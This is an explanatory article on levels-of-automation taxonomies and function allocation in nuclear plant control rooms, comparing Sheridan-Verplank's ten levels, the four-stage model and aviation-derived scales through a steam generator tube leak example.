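# Levels of automation taxonomies in nuclear plant control

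## Why does a nuclear plant need levels between manual and automatic control?

A level-of-automation taxonomy is a graded list of the ways people and machines can divide a task, from a person doing all the work to a machine doing all of it. At the levels in between, they share the work, for instance when a computer proposes an action but acts only after a person approves it. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank wrote the best-known list, which has ten levels, in 1978 for remotely operated undersea robots. Engineers and regulators later applied the idea to aircraft and nuclear power plants.

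A nuclear plant needs the whole range of levels from manual to automatic control. Some functions have to be automatic because people are too slow to perform them. Others stay with people by law or policy. A large share could be done by either a person or a machine, or work best when a person does some of the steps and a machine does the others.

### What the control room crew does

Operators run a nuclear plant from a control room where they cannot see the reactor, the pumps or the turbine. They learn the state of the plant from instruments and change it with switches or screen controls. Their work has four parts. They monitor the readings and alarms. They assess the situation by working out what plant condition would explain the readings. They plan a response, usually by choosing among written procedures for foreseeable events. Then they carry out the response and check that the plant reacts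 as it should.

In *A Methodology for Allocating Nuclear Power Plant Control Functions*, a study for the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), Pulliam, Price and colleagues (1983) remarked that an operator typically acts by giving a spoken command or briefly touching a control, and that neither reveals how the operator reached the decision.

Responding to a leak in a steam generator tube involves all four parts of the job. In a pressurised water reactor, pumps drive water through the reactor core under enough pressure to keep it from boiling. The hot water then flows through thousands of thin metal tubes inside large vessels called steam generators. A plant usually has two to four of them. Heat passes through the tube walls into a separate supply of water, which boils into steam for the turbine. The reactor side is at higher pressure, so a hole in a tube lets radioactive water into the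 steam side and raises radiation readings there. The crew has to recognise the leak, identify the affected generator, choose the matching procedure and close valves to isolate that generator.

If the tube has ruptured, the operator must take several actions quickly. *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* (2025), a literature review by NRC staff, lists the main ones: stopping main feedwater to the damaged generator, closing its main steam isolation valve, closing drain and blowdown valves, and redirecting auxiliary feedwater to the other generators. A crew that isolated the wrong generator would leave the leak open and lose the use of an undamaged generator, so a correct assessment matters as much as speed.

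### Protection, routine control and manual action

Automatic protection acts when a measurement crosses a safety limit. The best-known example is the reactor trip, in which the protection system drops control rods into the core and stops the chain reaction without needing anyone's approval. In the tube rupture that the NRC staff describe, the reactor will probably trip by itself, and the operator trips it by hand only if the automatic trip fails.

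A nuclear plant needs intermediate levels of control because whether an operator can usefully take over depends on how fast a failure develops. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) gave the pressurised water reactor as an example of a plant that can fail within a few seconds, too fast for anyone to intervene usefully. She argued that designers must then provide a reliable automatic response, however much it costs, and that if they cannot, and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. She accepted manual shutdown where the process can wait several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. Pulliam and colleagues added that people still control a safety system that operators cannot override, because designers and regulators settled its behaviour years earlier.

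Routine automatic control runs continuously in normal operation and holds some quantity near a chosen value, the set point. For example, one controller adds water to the pressuriser, the tank that controls pressure on the reactor side, when its water level falls.

Much of the remaining work is manual action under a written procedure, such as the valve closures after a tube rupture. As the NRC review notes, the procedure already dictates these steps, so a designer could automate them and leave the operator free for decisions that take more judgement. Whether to automate them is a question of function allocation.

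### From Fitts's list to a nuclear method

A function is something the plant has to accomplish, such as producing steam or cooling the core. Function allocation means deciding, during design, which functions go to people, which to machines and which to both. *Function Allocation* (2025), a conference paper from Idaho National Laboratory, starts with two questions, whether complete automation is mandatory and whether it is achievable. If either answer is no, designers have to divide the work between people and machines. According to the NRC review, both answers are yes in very few situations.

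The oldest well-known aid for dividing work between people and machines is a two-column list in a 1951 report on air navigation and traffic control, edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts. Fitts considered people better at sensing faint signals, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant experience and exercising judgement. He considered machines better at reacting fast, applying force smoothly, repeating routine work, calculating and doing many things at once. Later writers shortened the two headings to HABA-MABA, for "humans are better at, machines are better at".

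The machine column of Fitts's list has grown with every decade of computing, so a designer cannot treat it as fixed. The list also compares people and machines one ability at a time. Bainbridge, following earlier critics, objected that giving each the tasks it does best ignores how the two will work together and how the operator will stay skilled and motivated. The idea has lasted despite these weaknesses. The NRC staff reviewed 123 works, nearly all published after 1983, and found that few cited Fitts by name. Most still assigned detection and routine work to machines and decisions to people, which is close to his original division.

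Pulliam and colleagues wanted a procedure that a design team could follow. Some of them worked for a firm that had earlier studied military procurement. Defense Department rules required designers to allocate control functions in an orderly way across a whole system, but the firm had not found one case in which they had done so. Pulliam and colleagues wrote that, in practice, designers tended to automate whatever was easy to automate, including tasks that people might do better, and often left the most burdensome tasks to the crew.

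In their method, a panel of engineers and human factors specialists (people who fit equipment to its users) considers the functions one at a time. A somewhat simplified version follows.

1. The panel asks whether automation is mandatory. It is if heat or radiation keeps people out, if the task exceeds human speed or ability, or if law or safety policy demands it. The panel then checks that engineers can actually build the automation.
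2. It asks whether human performance is mandatory. Law or a labour agreement may require it, automation may be infeasible, or the function may involve a policy choice, such as whether the plant runs at all. The panel then checks that people can do the job.
3. For a function that passes through both questions undecided, the panel looks at the steps inside it, such as sensing, interpreting, deciding and operating controls. It estimates how well a person and a machine would each perform, and asks whether one is clearly preferable.
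4. If neither is, the panel may split the function and give some steps to the operator and others to automation.
5. For every function that goes to automation, the panel specifies what role remains for the operator, including emergency control.

Designers rework any function that neither the operator nor the automation can perform. Later tests may overturn the whole allocation of functions between the two.

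The third step depends on separate estimates of how well people and machines perform a task. The study rejected the assumption, sometimes made by designers, that a machine must be good at whatever people do badly. It plotted human performance on one axis and machine performance on the other. Both do well at slowly sorting objects by size, for example, and badly at weighing many competing values against one another. Where both perform acceptably and about equally well, performance gives no strong reason to choose between them, and the panel can decide on cost, crew preference or experience with proven designs. The axes have no numbers because the study had no way to measure either kind of performance for a plant that did not yet exist. The chart helps a panel set out its reasoning, but the answer still rests on expert judgement, as the study acknowledged.

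They also concluded that a large proportion of functions should be divided between people and machines. Their worked example is the ventilation of a building next to the reactor, which is neither wholly manual nor wholly automatic. Thermostats switch the fans, cooling and heating, and the equipment raises alarms. The operator recognises abnormal conditions, has the thermostats reset with the seasons, starts emergency fans and rearranges the dampers to contain a radiation leak.

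The response to the tube leak divides into tasks in much the same way. The trip has to be automatic. A computer can quickly compare readings to identify the leaking generator, but a faulty radiation monitor could mislead it, and an experienced operator might notice the fault. Either can easily close the valves. Because these tasks differ, the method gives no single answer for the whole event.

### What automation leaves to people

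Bainbridge's paper concerns what happens to the operator after a system is automated. A designer may think operators are unreliable and try to remove them from the system. Bainbridge saw two ironies in this. Designers also make errors, and those errors can be a major source of trouble in operation. The designer also still leaves the operator every task that nobody could work out how to automate, so the operator is left with an arbitrary collection of duties that no longer includes the easy ones.

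The hardest of these duties is taking over when the automation fails. Manual skill fades without use, so an expert operator who has spent months watching may handle the controls like a beginner. Takeovers usually happen when something is wrong with the plant and the task demands more skill than normal. An operator who has to step in suddenly also has no time to learn what the process is doing. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their turn to get a feel for this.

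Bainbridge, citing laboratory studies of vigilance, held that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. A control room is busier than a vigilance experiment, and she assigned the detection of rare faults to automatic alarms anyway, but that leaves open who will notice when the alarms stop working.

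Human factors specialists use three terms to describe these difficulties. *Situation awareness* is the operator's understanding of what the plant is doing, what that means and what will happen next. In the tube leak, it means knowing that radiation is rising on one steam line, that a tube in that generator has probably failed, and that reactor water will keep escaping as long as the pressure difference lasts. *Workload* is how much attention and effort the work demands compared with what the person can give, and it can be too low as well as too high. The *out-of-the-loop problem* is that people who have only been monitoring have difficulty noticing a fault and taking over.

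Pulliam and colleagues gave a nuclear example of the last of these. Suppose the reactor side begins to lose a little water, perhaps through a leaking steam generator tube, while an automatic controller is holding the pressuriser level. The controller makes up the loss from reserves, so the level looks normal and the operator may notice nothing until an alarm sounds. The operator's first response is then to call for more water from the reserves, without realising that they are already empty. The controller has worked as designed, but it has removed the early sign that an operator adjusting the level by hand would have had.

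Automation does not always reduce workload, either. Bainbridge reported a 1980 experiment by Ephrath in which performance was worse with computer assistance, because the operators made the decisions anyway and then had to check the computer as well. The same problem could arise in any design in which a machine proposes actions and a person approves them. Bainbridge argued from earlier studies and experience of process control, without new measurements, so the paper gives good reasons to expect these effects in a nuclear control room but does not show how large they are there.

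Pulliam and colleagues advised designers to give operators some tasks that a machine could do equally well, as long as they were neither demeaning nor too difficult, so that the crew would stay active and keep an up-to-date picture of the plant. Comparing human and machine abilities alone would not lead to this advice. The later literature leans the same way. Of the 123 works in the NRC review, 111 discussed how to keep people in the loop, and the reviewers found overwhelming support for a moderate level of automation. However, this support is a count of recommendations, which can spread without much new evidence.

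Designers also need a definition of "moderate" before they can build to it. For the tube leak, it could mean a computer that identifies the affected generator and leaves the valves to the crew, one that lists the valves and closes them once an operator approves, or one that closes them after a short delay unless an operator intervenes. If the operator is busy with something else for a minute, the valves stay open in the first two designs but start closing in the third.

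## What do Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels say?

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed what engineers knew about controlling undersea vehicles from a distance. A teleoperator is a vehicle or mechanical arm, with sensors and motors, that a person controls remotely. The report came from the Man-Machine Systems Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and covered underwater search, object recovery and work with mechanical arms. The Office of Naval Research sponsored Sheridan's work on the subject, according to the Naval Ocean Systems Center.

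Human divers were reaching their depth limits, and going deeper put them at serious risk. Fixed automation could do identical tasks repeatedly, but many undersea jobs varied, and nobody could yet build a robot to do those unaided. Sheridan and his colleagues therefore wanted to add modest computer help to remotely controlled vehicles and leave planning and higher-level decisions to a person.

In what Sheridan and Verplank called supervisory control, a remote machine has its own computer and can run by itself for short periods under restricted conditions. A person monitors the machine and occasionally reprograms it or takes direct control.

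T. L. Brooks, a student in the laboratory, was building a system of this kind. To have a mechanical arm unscrew a nut, the operator guided the arm to the nut, recorded its position and entered a short list of commands: grip, turn half a circle, pull. If the arm met more than a set force when it pulled, the nut was still on the bolt, and the arm turned it again. Once the nut came free, control returned to the operator, who could also take over at any moment by pulling the control stick.

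In this example the operator and the computer trade control, because each does the whole task in turn. They would share control if they worked on the task at the same time. De Winter, who studies automated driving at Delft University of Technology, credits Sheridan and Verplank as the first to address the choice between trading and sharing control.

The chapter on supervisory control in the National Research Council's *Research Needs for Human Factors* (1983) extended the idea to process plants, including nuclear ones, and described jobs in which operators have a great deal of responsibility and very little to do. Nuclear operators adjust automatic controllers, watch them and step in when necessary.

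Sheridan later explained in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that he and Verplank wrote the ten levels to counter the popular notion that a system was either automated or not. When critics complained that the list gave designers no guidance on how to use it, he replied that he and Verplank had never intended the original report to give any. The list can therefore describe a proposed design for the tube leak, but it gives no reason to prefer one level to another.

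### The ten levels in two wordings

Most later authors quote a shorter version of the list, which Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published in 2000 in a paper that also divided tasks into four stages. MITRE, a research organisation that works for U.S. government agencies, gives the title of their table as "Levels of Automation of Decision and Action Selection", so the levels concern a decision and the action that follows from it.

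The table below paraphrases both versions and applies each level to the decision of which main steam isolation valve to close during the tube leak. In this example, the plant has four steam generators, A to D, and the leak is in B.

| Level | 1978 version | 2000 version | Closing the valve on generator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The human does everything up to the point of handing the decision to the computer to carry out. | The computer gives no help. The human makes all decisions and takes all actions. | The operator works out that B is leaking and closes its valve. |
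| 2 | The computer helps by finding the options. | The computer offers a complete set of options. | The computer lists the four valves. The operator picks one and closes it. |
| 3 | The computer helps find the options and suggests one, which the human may ignore. | The computer narrows the options to a few. | 1978: the computer lists four valves and recommends B. 2000: it lists only A and B. |
| 4 | The computer selects an action, which the human may or may not carry out. | The computer suggests one option. | The computer displays "close B". The operator closes the valve or leaves it open. |
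| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the human approves. | The computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. | The computer proposes B and closes the valve after the operator presses "approve". |
| 6 | The computer selects an action and informs the human in ample time to stop it. | The computer allows the human a limited time for a veto, then acts. | The computer announces that it will close B, and does so unless the operator presses "stop" in time. |
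| 7 | The computer does the whole job and always reports it. | The computer acts, then always reports. | The computer closes B and displays a message. |
| 8 | The computer does the whole job and reports it only if the human asks. | The computer reports only if the human asks. | The computer closes B. The operator can look up the action. |
| 9 | The computer does the whole job and reports it only if it decides that the human should know. | The computer reports only if it decides to. | The computer closes B and displays a message only if its program calls for one. |
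| 10 | The computer decides whether to do the job at all, and then whether to report it. | The computer decides everything and ignores the human. | The computer decides whether to isolate a generator, and closes B without involving the operator. |

The shorter 2000 version changed the bottom of the scale. At the lowest levels of the 1978 list, the human makes the decision and the computer then carries it out, as *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019) also describes. At level 1 of the 2000 version, a person does everything. The older wording fits a control room better because even an operator who makes every decision alone only works a switch, and powered equipment elsewhere in the plant moves the valve.

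Levels 3 and 4 also changed. In the 1978 version, the computer recommends a single option at level 3, and at level 4 it selects an action that the human can carry out or not. Slides from GSAW (2020), a workshop on satellite ground systems, use these older definitions. In the 2000 version, the computer only draws up a shortlist at level 3, and the single recommendation moves up to level 4. In a third version, given for air traffic control by the online aviation safety library SKYbrary, the computer ranks the options at level 3. An engineer who asks for "level 3" in the tube leak could therefore get a recommendation to close B, a choice between A and B, or all four valves in order of priority. With the shortlist, the operator still has to do the hard part, working out which of two generators is leaking.

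At level 6, the 1978 wording guarantees the human enough time to stop the action, while the 2000 wording only limits that time. At level 10 in the 1978 version, the computer also decides whether to do the job at all, and it may report the result. The 2000 version replaces both points with a computer that ignores the human.

The changes probably date from before 2000, because the U.S. Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) included a list with the same shortlist and limited veto in its 2003 design standard and credited it to works from 1996 and 1998. Later authors often treat the two versions as one. Shneiderman's *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), for example, presents the 2000 wording as the "Sheridan-Verplank levels". Anyone who specifies a level by number should therefore also define it.

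### Six questions behind each number

Each level combines the answers to six questions about the operator and the computer. The next table lists each answer separately. It uses the 2000 version because only that version has a distinct step for narrowing the options. A dash means the question does not apply because the operator is the one who acts.

| Level | Who finds the options? | Who narrows them? | Who selects one? | Who must approve? | Who acts? | Who learns of it afterwards? |
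|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Operator | Operator | – | Operator | – |
| 2 | Computer | Operator | Operator | – | Operator | – |
| 3 | Computer | Computer | Operator | – | Operator | – |
| 4 | Computer | Computer | Computer suggests, operator decides | – | Operator | – |
| 5 | Computer | Computer | Computer | Operator | Computer | Not specified |
| 6 | Computer | Computer | Computer | Nobody, but the operator has a veto | Computer | Not specified |
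| 7 | Computer | Computer | Computer | Nobody | Computer | Operator, always |
| 8 | Computer | Computer | Computer | Nobody | Computer | Operator, on request |
| 9 | Computer | Computer | Computer | Nobody | Computer | Operator, if the program calls for it |
| 10 | Computer | Computer | Computer | Nobody | Computer | Nobody |

From level 1 to level 4, the computer takes over more of the thinking, but the operator still carries out the action, such as closing a valve. At level 5 the computer closes the valve if the operator approves. At level 6 it no longer needs approval, though the operator can still veto the action, and at level 7 the operator loses the veto. The steps are therefore very unequal in size, so a system at level 8 is not twice as automated as one at level 4. Some critics doubt that these differences belong on a single scale.

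The table has gaps at levels 5 and 6 because neither version of the list covers whether the operator learns that the action has succeeded. For example, a valve can stick after the computer commands it to close. A designer who chooses either level still has to specify how the operator will find out whether the action succeeded.

From level 7 to level 9, the computer picks valve B and closes it, and only the report to the operator changes. Level 10 in the 2000 version leaves the operator out altogether. Level 10 adds a task for the computer only in the 1978 version, where it also decides whether the job needs doing.

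What the operator is told can still matter a great deal. The pressuriser controller that hides a small leak by adding water from reserves adds the same water at levels 7, 8 and 9. If the control room display announces every addition, the controller works at level 7 and the operator has an early sign of the leak. If the operator has to look up the flow of added water, it works at level 8. If an alarm sounds only when the reserves fall below a set point, it works at level 9. Level 9 doesn't require an advanced computer, because an alarm threshold that an engineer fixed years earlier counts as the computer deciding whether to inform people.

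The FAA standard calls automation with poor feedback "silent" and warns that it may lead to coordination and system failures. The standard's minimum requirements for any automated system include giving the user enough information to know what the automation is doing and what it is set to do next. Levels 8 to 10 are hard to reconcile with that requirement.

Designers in at least one other field seem to avoid those levels. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) applied the 2000 list to software that helps people explore data through charts. It found only five of the ten levels in use, and at the highest of these the system acted on its own and then informed the human. This is weak evidence about plants, because charting software carries none of the risks of a reactor. But it suggests that the list makes finer distinctions at the top than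 many designers need.

### From approval to veto

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most for a design in which automation proposes an action. At level 5, *operation by consent*, the automation acts only after an operator approves the action. At level 6, a form of *operation by exception*, the automation acts by itself unless an operator stops it or a defined situation requires a human decision.

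At both levels the computer picks valve B, shows its choice to the operator and can close the valve. The two screens could look almost identical, but the levels differ in what happens if the operator does nothing.

An operator may stay silent because he or she agrees with the proposal and sees no need to respond, is still checking the radiation readings, or is dealing with another alarm and has not seen the message. The computer receives no input in any of these cases. At level 5 it treats silence as a refusal or a delay and leaves the valve open, while at level 6 it treats silence as permission and closes the valve when the time runs out.

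Which design is safer depends on whether the computer has picked the right generator. If it correctly proposes B and the operator is too busy to respond, the level 5 design lets the leak continue, while the level 6 design isolates B. If a faulty radiation monitor has led the computer to propose A and the operator doesn't respond, the level 5 design leaves all four valves open, while the level 6 design isolates the wrong generator.

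The change of wording at level 6 is important because the length of the veto period also matters. If an operator needs two minutes to compare the readings from four steam lines, a thirty-second veto period is too short for a considered decision, and the design is in practice close to level 7. A five-minute period leaves time for the check, but the leak continues for those five minutes whenever the operator says nothing, and the design loses much of the speed that justified choosing level 6.

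The two levels also differ in what the plant's records can show after an event. At level 5 the records can show that someone approved the action, while at level 6 they may show only that nobody objected. The FAA standard notes that people sometimes accept automated decisions without cross-checking them, so even an approval does not prove that the operator checked the proposal.

For tasks with greater uncertainty and risk, the FAA standard recommends that automation go no further than suggesting a preferred action. That is level 4 on the 2000 scale, so the recommendation excludes level 5, where the system acts only if the operator approves. The standard takes this recommendation from a 1998 National Research Council report and provides no experiment comparing the two levels. A nuclear designer could not apply it on the basis of risk alone, because the reactor trip protects against some of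 the most serious accidents in the plant and has to work without approval.

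## What does the four-stage model of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens add?

The ten levels grade how a person and a computer share a decision and the action that follows it, but they leave out most of the work that comes before the decision. During the tube leak, a computer in one control room might compare the radiation readings from all four steam lines and identify generator B as the leaking one. In another room, the operator might have to compare the readings alone. If both operators then choose and close the valve without help, both rooms are at level 1 for that decision, even though the first room's computer has already done the hardest part of the job.

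*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages, each of which can have its own level of automation. This separates the kind of work a machine does from how much of it the machine does.

### The four stages

The stages follow a simple account of how people handle information and closely match the four parts of an operator's job, which are monitoring, assessing, planning and responding.

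- *Information acquisition* means sensing and registering data. At a low level, a machine might only point a sensor. At a moderate level it sorts readings by priority or highlights some of them, and at a high level it filters them, so that the operator sees only those it has selected.
- *Information analysis* means drawing conclusions from the data. A display that projects a trend a few minutes ahead does a little of this work. A program that combines several measurements into one diagnosis does much more.
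- *Decision and action selection* means choosing what to do. The 2000 wording of the ten levels applies here.
- *Action implementation* means carrying out the choice. Parasuraman and colleagues used the photocopier as an example, since a person can sort and staple the pages by hand or press a button and have the machine do it.

A system's profile consists of four values, one for each stage, which can differ widely. Parasuraman and colleagues described a missile defence system with high automation in the first three stages and low automation in the last, which left a person in control of the firing. In the reverse case, an operator might work out unaided that generator B is leaking, decide to isolate it, and press one button that starts an automatic sequence of valve closures.

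### Profiles of four control room systems

The approximate grades below describe how much of each stage's work the machine does. The valve and the leak come from the running example.

| System | Acquiring information | Analysing it | Selecting an action | Carrying it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm system | High: scans many readings and draws attention to the abnormal one | Low: compares a reading with a set point | None | None |
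| Diagnostic aid | High: collects readings from all four generators | High: combines them and names B | None | None |
| Computer-based procedure that recommends a step | High: collects the readings the step requires | Moderate: checks whether the conditions for the step hold | Moderate: recommends closing the valve on B | None: the operator closes the valve |
| Automatic reactor trip | High: reads the protection sensors | High: finds that a measurement has crossed its limit | Full: selects a trip without approval | Full: releases the control rods |

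The alarm system and the reactor trip both compare measurements with limits, but the trip has a higher grade for analysis. After an alarm, the crew still has to work out the cause. The trip requires no diagnosis, because crossing the limit is enough reason to shut the reactor down. A system can therefore have a high grade for analysis without a sophisticated computer.

The profiles also help a designer trace the effects of a fault. If a radiation monitor on generator A reads too high, the alarm system draws attention to the wrong steam line but leaves the diagnosis open. The diagnostic aid may name A, and an operator who believes it will start from the wrong conclusion. The computer-based procedure may recommend closing the valve on A. In all three cases the operator can still catch the error before any valve moves. But if the trip system accepts a false signal, it shuts down the reactor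 before anyone can check.

### From a profile to a design

Designers can also use the model to choose levels of automation. They first decide what to automate and identify which of the four stages it involves. They then set a provisional level for each stage and consider how it would affect the people using the system. Parasuraman and colleagues called these effects the primary criteria and named four.

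A display that organises scattered readings can reduce *workload*, but a diagnostic aid that needs a lot of typing before it gives an answer can add to it, often when the crew is busiest. *Situation awareness* can suffer when a computer repeatedly makes the choices, because the operator no longer has to weigh the readings behind them. *Complacency*, a failure to check automation that is usually right, is most likely when the operator has several other things to do. *Skill loss* follows when people stop practising a task, as Bainbridge had warned.

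If a level does badly on these criteria, the designers change it and assess it again. Parasuraman and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which research shows that level 4 improves on manual work and that performance gets worse above level 6. In that case, the primary criteria would limit the choice to levels 4 to 6.

Designers next apply the secondary criteria, chiefly the reliability of the automation and the consequences of a wrong action. *Designing automation for human use*, a companion paper by Parasuraman from the same year, also lists how easily the automation fits with other systems. Reliability affects trust, and operators may ignore a diagnostic aid that often identifies the wrong generator. An imperfect aid can still be useful if the operator knows its limits and can see the original readings, which is a reason to highlight important readings and keep the others on the screen.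 Designers adjust the level again based on these criteria, then repeat the process for the remaining stages.

The procedure goes further than the 1978 list, which gave no guidance on choosing a level. But the model is a less objective basis for that choice than Parasuraman and colleagues claimed, because the procedure has no weights for the criteria. If a diagnostic aid lowers workload but also makes operators less likely to notice a faulty monitor, two design teams could follow every step and settle on different levels. The companion paper reviews several mathematical models of how people work with automation and leaves combining them with the qualitative criteria to future research.

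### High-risk decisions

Parasuraman and colleagues accepted high levels of automation for information acquisition and analysis if the automation was reliable. They were more cautious about decisions. For high-risk decisions, they recommended level 4 or below, where the computer at most suggests an action. They defined risk as the severity of an error multiplied by its probability.

Their main reason was that a person may have to take over when the automation fails, and someone who has been comparing the options knows more about the situation than someone who has been watching a computer choose. They cited an experiment in which people identified aircraft with help from a computer. Some received information about an aircraft's status and others a recommendation about what to do. Both kinds of help were useful when the computer was right, but when it was wrong, the recommendation did more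 harm.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens allowed high levels of decision automation where a person cannot respond in time, and gave the automatic insertion of a reactor's control rods as an example. They also allowed high levels where no operator will ever have to take over. This second exception rarely applies in a nuclear control room, because the crew remains responsible for the plant after nearly any failure.

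The identical limit in the FAA standard adds little independent support, because Wickens and Parasuraman had helped to edit the 1998 report behind it.

Separating the four stages also makes the limit at level 4 harder to justify. Moving from level 4 to level 5 changes only who carries out the action, which is the fourth stage. Most of the argument for stopping at level 4 is about choosing the action, which operators do at both levels. A designer could still prefer level 4 because pressing "approve" at level 5 takes less thought than finding and operating the right valve control, but that claim would need its own evidence.

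### Degree of automation

A profile makes it harder to say which of two systems is more automated. The *degree of automation* is a combined measure that rises when a stage is automated at a higher level or when a later stage is automated. Like the ten levels, it ranks systems without measuring how far apart they are.

Some pairs of systems can't be ranked. The diagnostic aid ranks above the alarm system because it does more of the analysis, and the reactor trip ranks above both. But the diagnostic aid can't be ranked against the computer-based procedure, because the aid does more analysis while the procedure reaches a later stage by recommending an action. To rank them, a designer would have to weigh analysis against decision-making, and there is no accepted way to do that.

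In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) defended a trade-off model which predicts that as the degree of automation rises, routine performance improves and workload falls, but people lose situation awareness and so perform worse when the automation fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. Experimental support for this prediction is mixed.

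The shape of the trade-off matters to a designer. If performance after a failure stays the same up to some degree of automation and drops only beyond it, the designer can automate up to that point without worsening it. If it declines steadily, every gain in routine work comes with worse performance after a failure. Better displays might also reduce that loss. According to slides on the trade-off from a NASA training site, transparency can lessen the harm from failures by supporting situation awareness. For the tube leak, that could mean a diagnostic aid that names B and also displays the four radiation readings it compared.

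### A separate scale for each stage

The 2000 paper defined ten levels for selecting an action but gave only examples of lower and higher automation for the other stages. SESAR, a European research programme on air traffic management, needed full scales to classify existing tools. Luca Save and Beatrice Feuerberg presented these scales in 2012 as the Level of Automation Taxonomy.

*Guidance Material for HP Automation Support* (Save, Tomasello and colleagues, 2013) sets out the complete version, with columns A to D for the four stages. Each column has its own levels: A0 to A5 for acquiring information, B0 to B5 for analysing it, C0 to C6 for selecting an action and D0 to D8 for carrying it out. Level 0 is unaided human work. Level 1 covers aids such as paper notes, which change how people think and remember but are not automation. Automation starts at level 2.

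The definitions separate arrangements that the ten levels combine. At C2 the system proposes one or more options, and the operator can choose something else. At C3 the operator can only pick from the system's options or ask for new ones. In the tube leak case, if a C3 system wrongly excluded generator B, an operator who suspected B might have no way to select it.

Column D has the most levels, which differ mainly in who starts the action and how far the operator can intervene once it is running.

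| Level | Who starts the action? | What can the operator do? |
|---|---|---|
| D0 | Operator | Carry out everything by hand |
| D1 | Operator | Use mechanical tools without software |
| D2 | Operator, for each action | Keep full control, with guidance or partial help from the system |
| D3 | Operator, for a whole sequence | Change or stop the sequence |
| D4 | Operator, for a whole sequence | Watch all of it and stop it |
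| D5 | System | Watch all of it, and change or stop it |
| D6 | System | Watch all of it and stop it |
| D7 | System | Watch part of it, with limited chances to stop it |
| D8 | System | Neither watch nor stop it until it ends |

The automatic isolation of generator B, which the operator starts with a button, would be at D3 if the operator could change the sequence while it ran, and at D4 if the operator could only stop it. The reactor trip is harder to place because in column D the ability to watch and the ability to intervene decline together. Operators can watch the rods go in, as at D6, but they can't stop them, as at D8.

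Column B has a different problem in a control room. Its highest level, B5, covers any system that compares data using criteria fixed by its designers and alerts the user when a result needs attention. Both the simple radiation alarm and the diagnostic aid qualify, although the aid replaces far more of the crew's own analysis. Save and colleagues built the taxonomy around 26 examples from aviation, though they considered it applicable to any field that uses automation.

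Several of those examples show why separate scales are useful. One is the system that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them how to avoid it. Normally the pilot disconnects the autopilot and flies the manoeuvre. Airbus developed a version in which the autopilot flies it while the pilot monitors and can take over. *Not all or nothing, not all the same* (Save, 2014) places the decision at C4 in both versions, because the system selects the manoeuvre either way. Only the level for the action changes, from D2 to D6. Some people outside the cockpit had assumed that the new version removed the pilot from the loop.

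Save also found cases where less automation worked better. Some tools that predict conflicts between aircraft alert the controller automatically, while others check for a conflict only when the controller asks. The automatic alerts were more helpful in simple airspace. Where many aircraft were climbing or descending, the predictions were less accurate, and checking on request avoided many nuisance alerts.

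In another case, one version of a tool for sequencing arrivals showed controllers that an aircraft needed to gain or lose a few minutes, while a more directive version gave an exact speed and a time to begin descent. Controllers working around difficult terrain preferred the first version because they could choose how to gain or lose the time. Nuclear designers face a similar choice between a computer that advises the crew to isolate generator B and one that specifies each valve movement. The aviation cases come from tests of particular tools, and Save and colleagues acknowledged that the available documentation had biased their selection, so the cases are more useful as warnings than as general rules.

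### Where the stages break down

Operators do not always gather information, analyse it, decide and act in that order. A crew that suspects generator B may act to get information, by stopping its feedwater and seeing whether its level keeps rising. An early guess also affects which readings operators look at, and a written procedure can tell them what to check before they have any explanation for the event.

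Parasuraman and colleagues accepted that their four stages greatly simplified human thinking. They noted that stages overlap in time and that perception and action often form a continuous cycle. They wanted to give designers a usable structure, not to settle how the mind works.

The four-stage model is useful for describing machines, because a designer can ask whether a computer diagnoses a leak, recommends a valve or closes it without assuming that the operator thinks in the same order. The model is less suited to predicting how people will perform. If operators learn about the plant partly by acting on it, automating the last stage, action, could also remove a source of information, and predictions that treat the stages separately could leave out this loss.

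Jamieson and Skraaning, human factors researchers with two decades of experience in process control simulators, pressed this objection in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*. They agreed with David Kaber's earlier suggestion that models of human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. They also doubted that separate scales for stages or functions would solve the problem. With enough scales, researchers might describe each design accurately but still be unable to make general predictions for the next designer.

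Jamieson and Skraaning pointed to another difficulty in process plants, where protections, controllers, scripts and programs operate together. During the tube leak, a controller may be adding water to the pressuriser while alarms sound, a computer-based procedure recommends a step and the protection system approaches a trip. A designer can draw a profile for each, but the model has no rule for combining these profiles into one for the control room.

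## How did nuclear regulators and designers adapt the scales?

When a company applies to build or modify a nuclear plant in the United States, NRC staff review whether operators can work with the proposed control room. The staff need to know what each automatic system will do, what it will leave to the crew and what the crew will see of its operation. Reviewers can use the ten levels and the four-stage model to describe such a system, but neither includes the questions they should ask an applicant.

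John O'Hara and James Higgins of Brookhaven National Laboratory, a U.S. government research centre, developed review guidance for the NRC in 2010. Earlier studies of new control room technology had ranked levels of automation, and the displays and controls for automatic systems, among the highest-priority issues. *Guidance for Human-system Interfaces to Automatic Systems* (O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2010) describes the method. The team examined automatic systems in several new plant designs and in other industries to find the features that matter to operators. They then read the research on those features, drew general principles from it and turned the principles into guidelines.

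### Six dimensions of an automatic system

The features fall under six dimensions, which O'Hara and colleagues treated as independent of one another.

- *Level* is how much of an activity the automation performs, from none to nearly all.
- *Function* is the part of the operator's work that it performs, such as detecting a change or planning a response.
- *Process* is the method by which it turns inputs into results, such as a control algorithm or a set of logical rules.
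- *Mode* is one of several ways of performing the same function, only one of which is active at a time. A navigation device, for example, may plan different routes for a driver and a pedestrian.
- *Flexibility* is whether the division of work can change during operation. In adaptable automation the operator changes it. In adaptive automation the system changes it when some condition arises, such as a high workload.
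- *Reliability* is how dependably the automation does its job. An alarm system can fail in two ways, by missing a real problem or by sounding without one.

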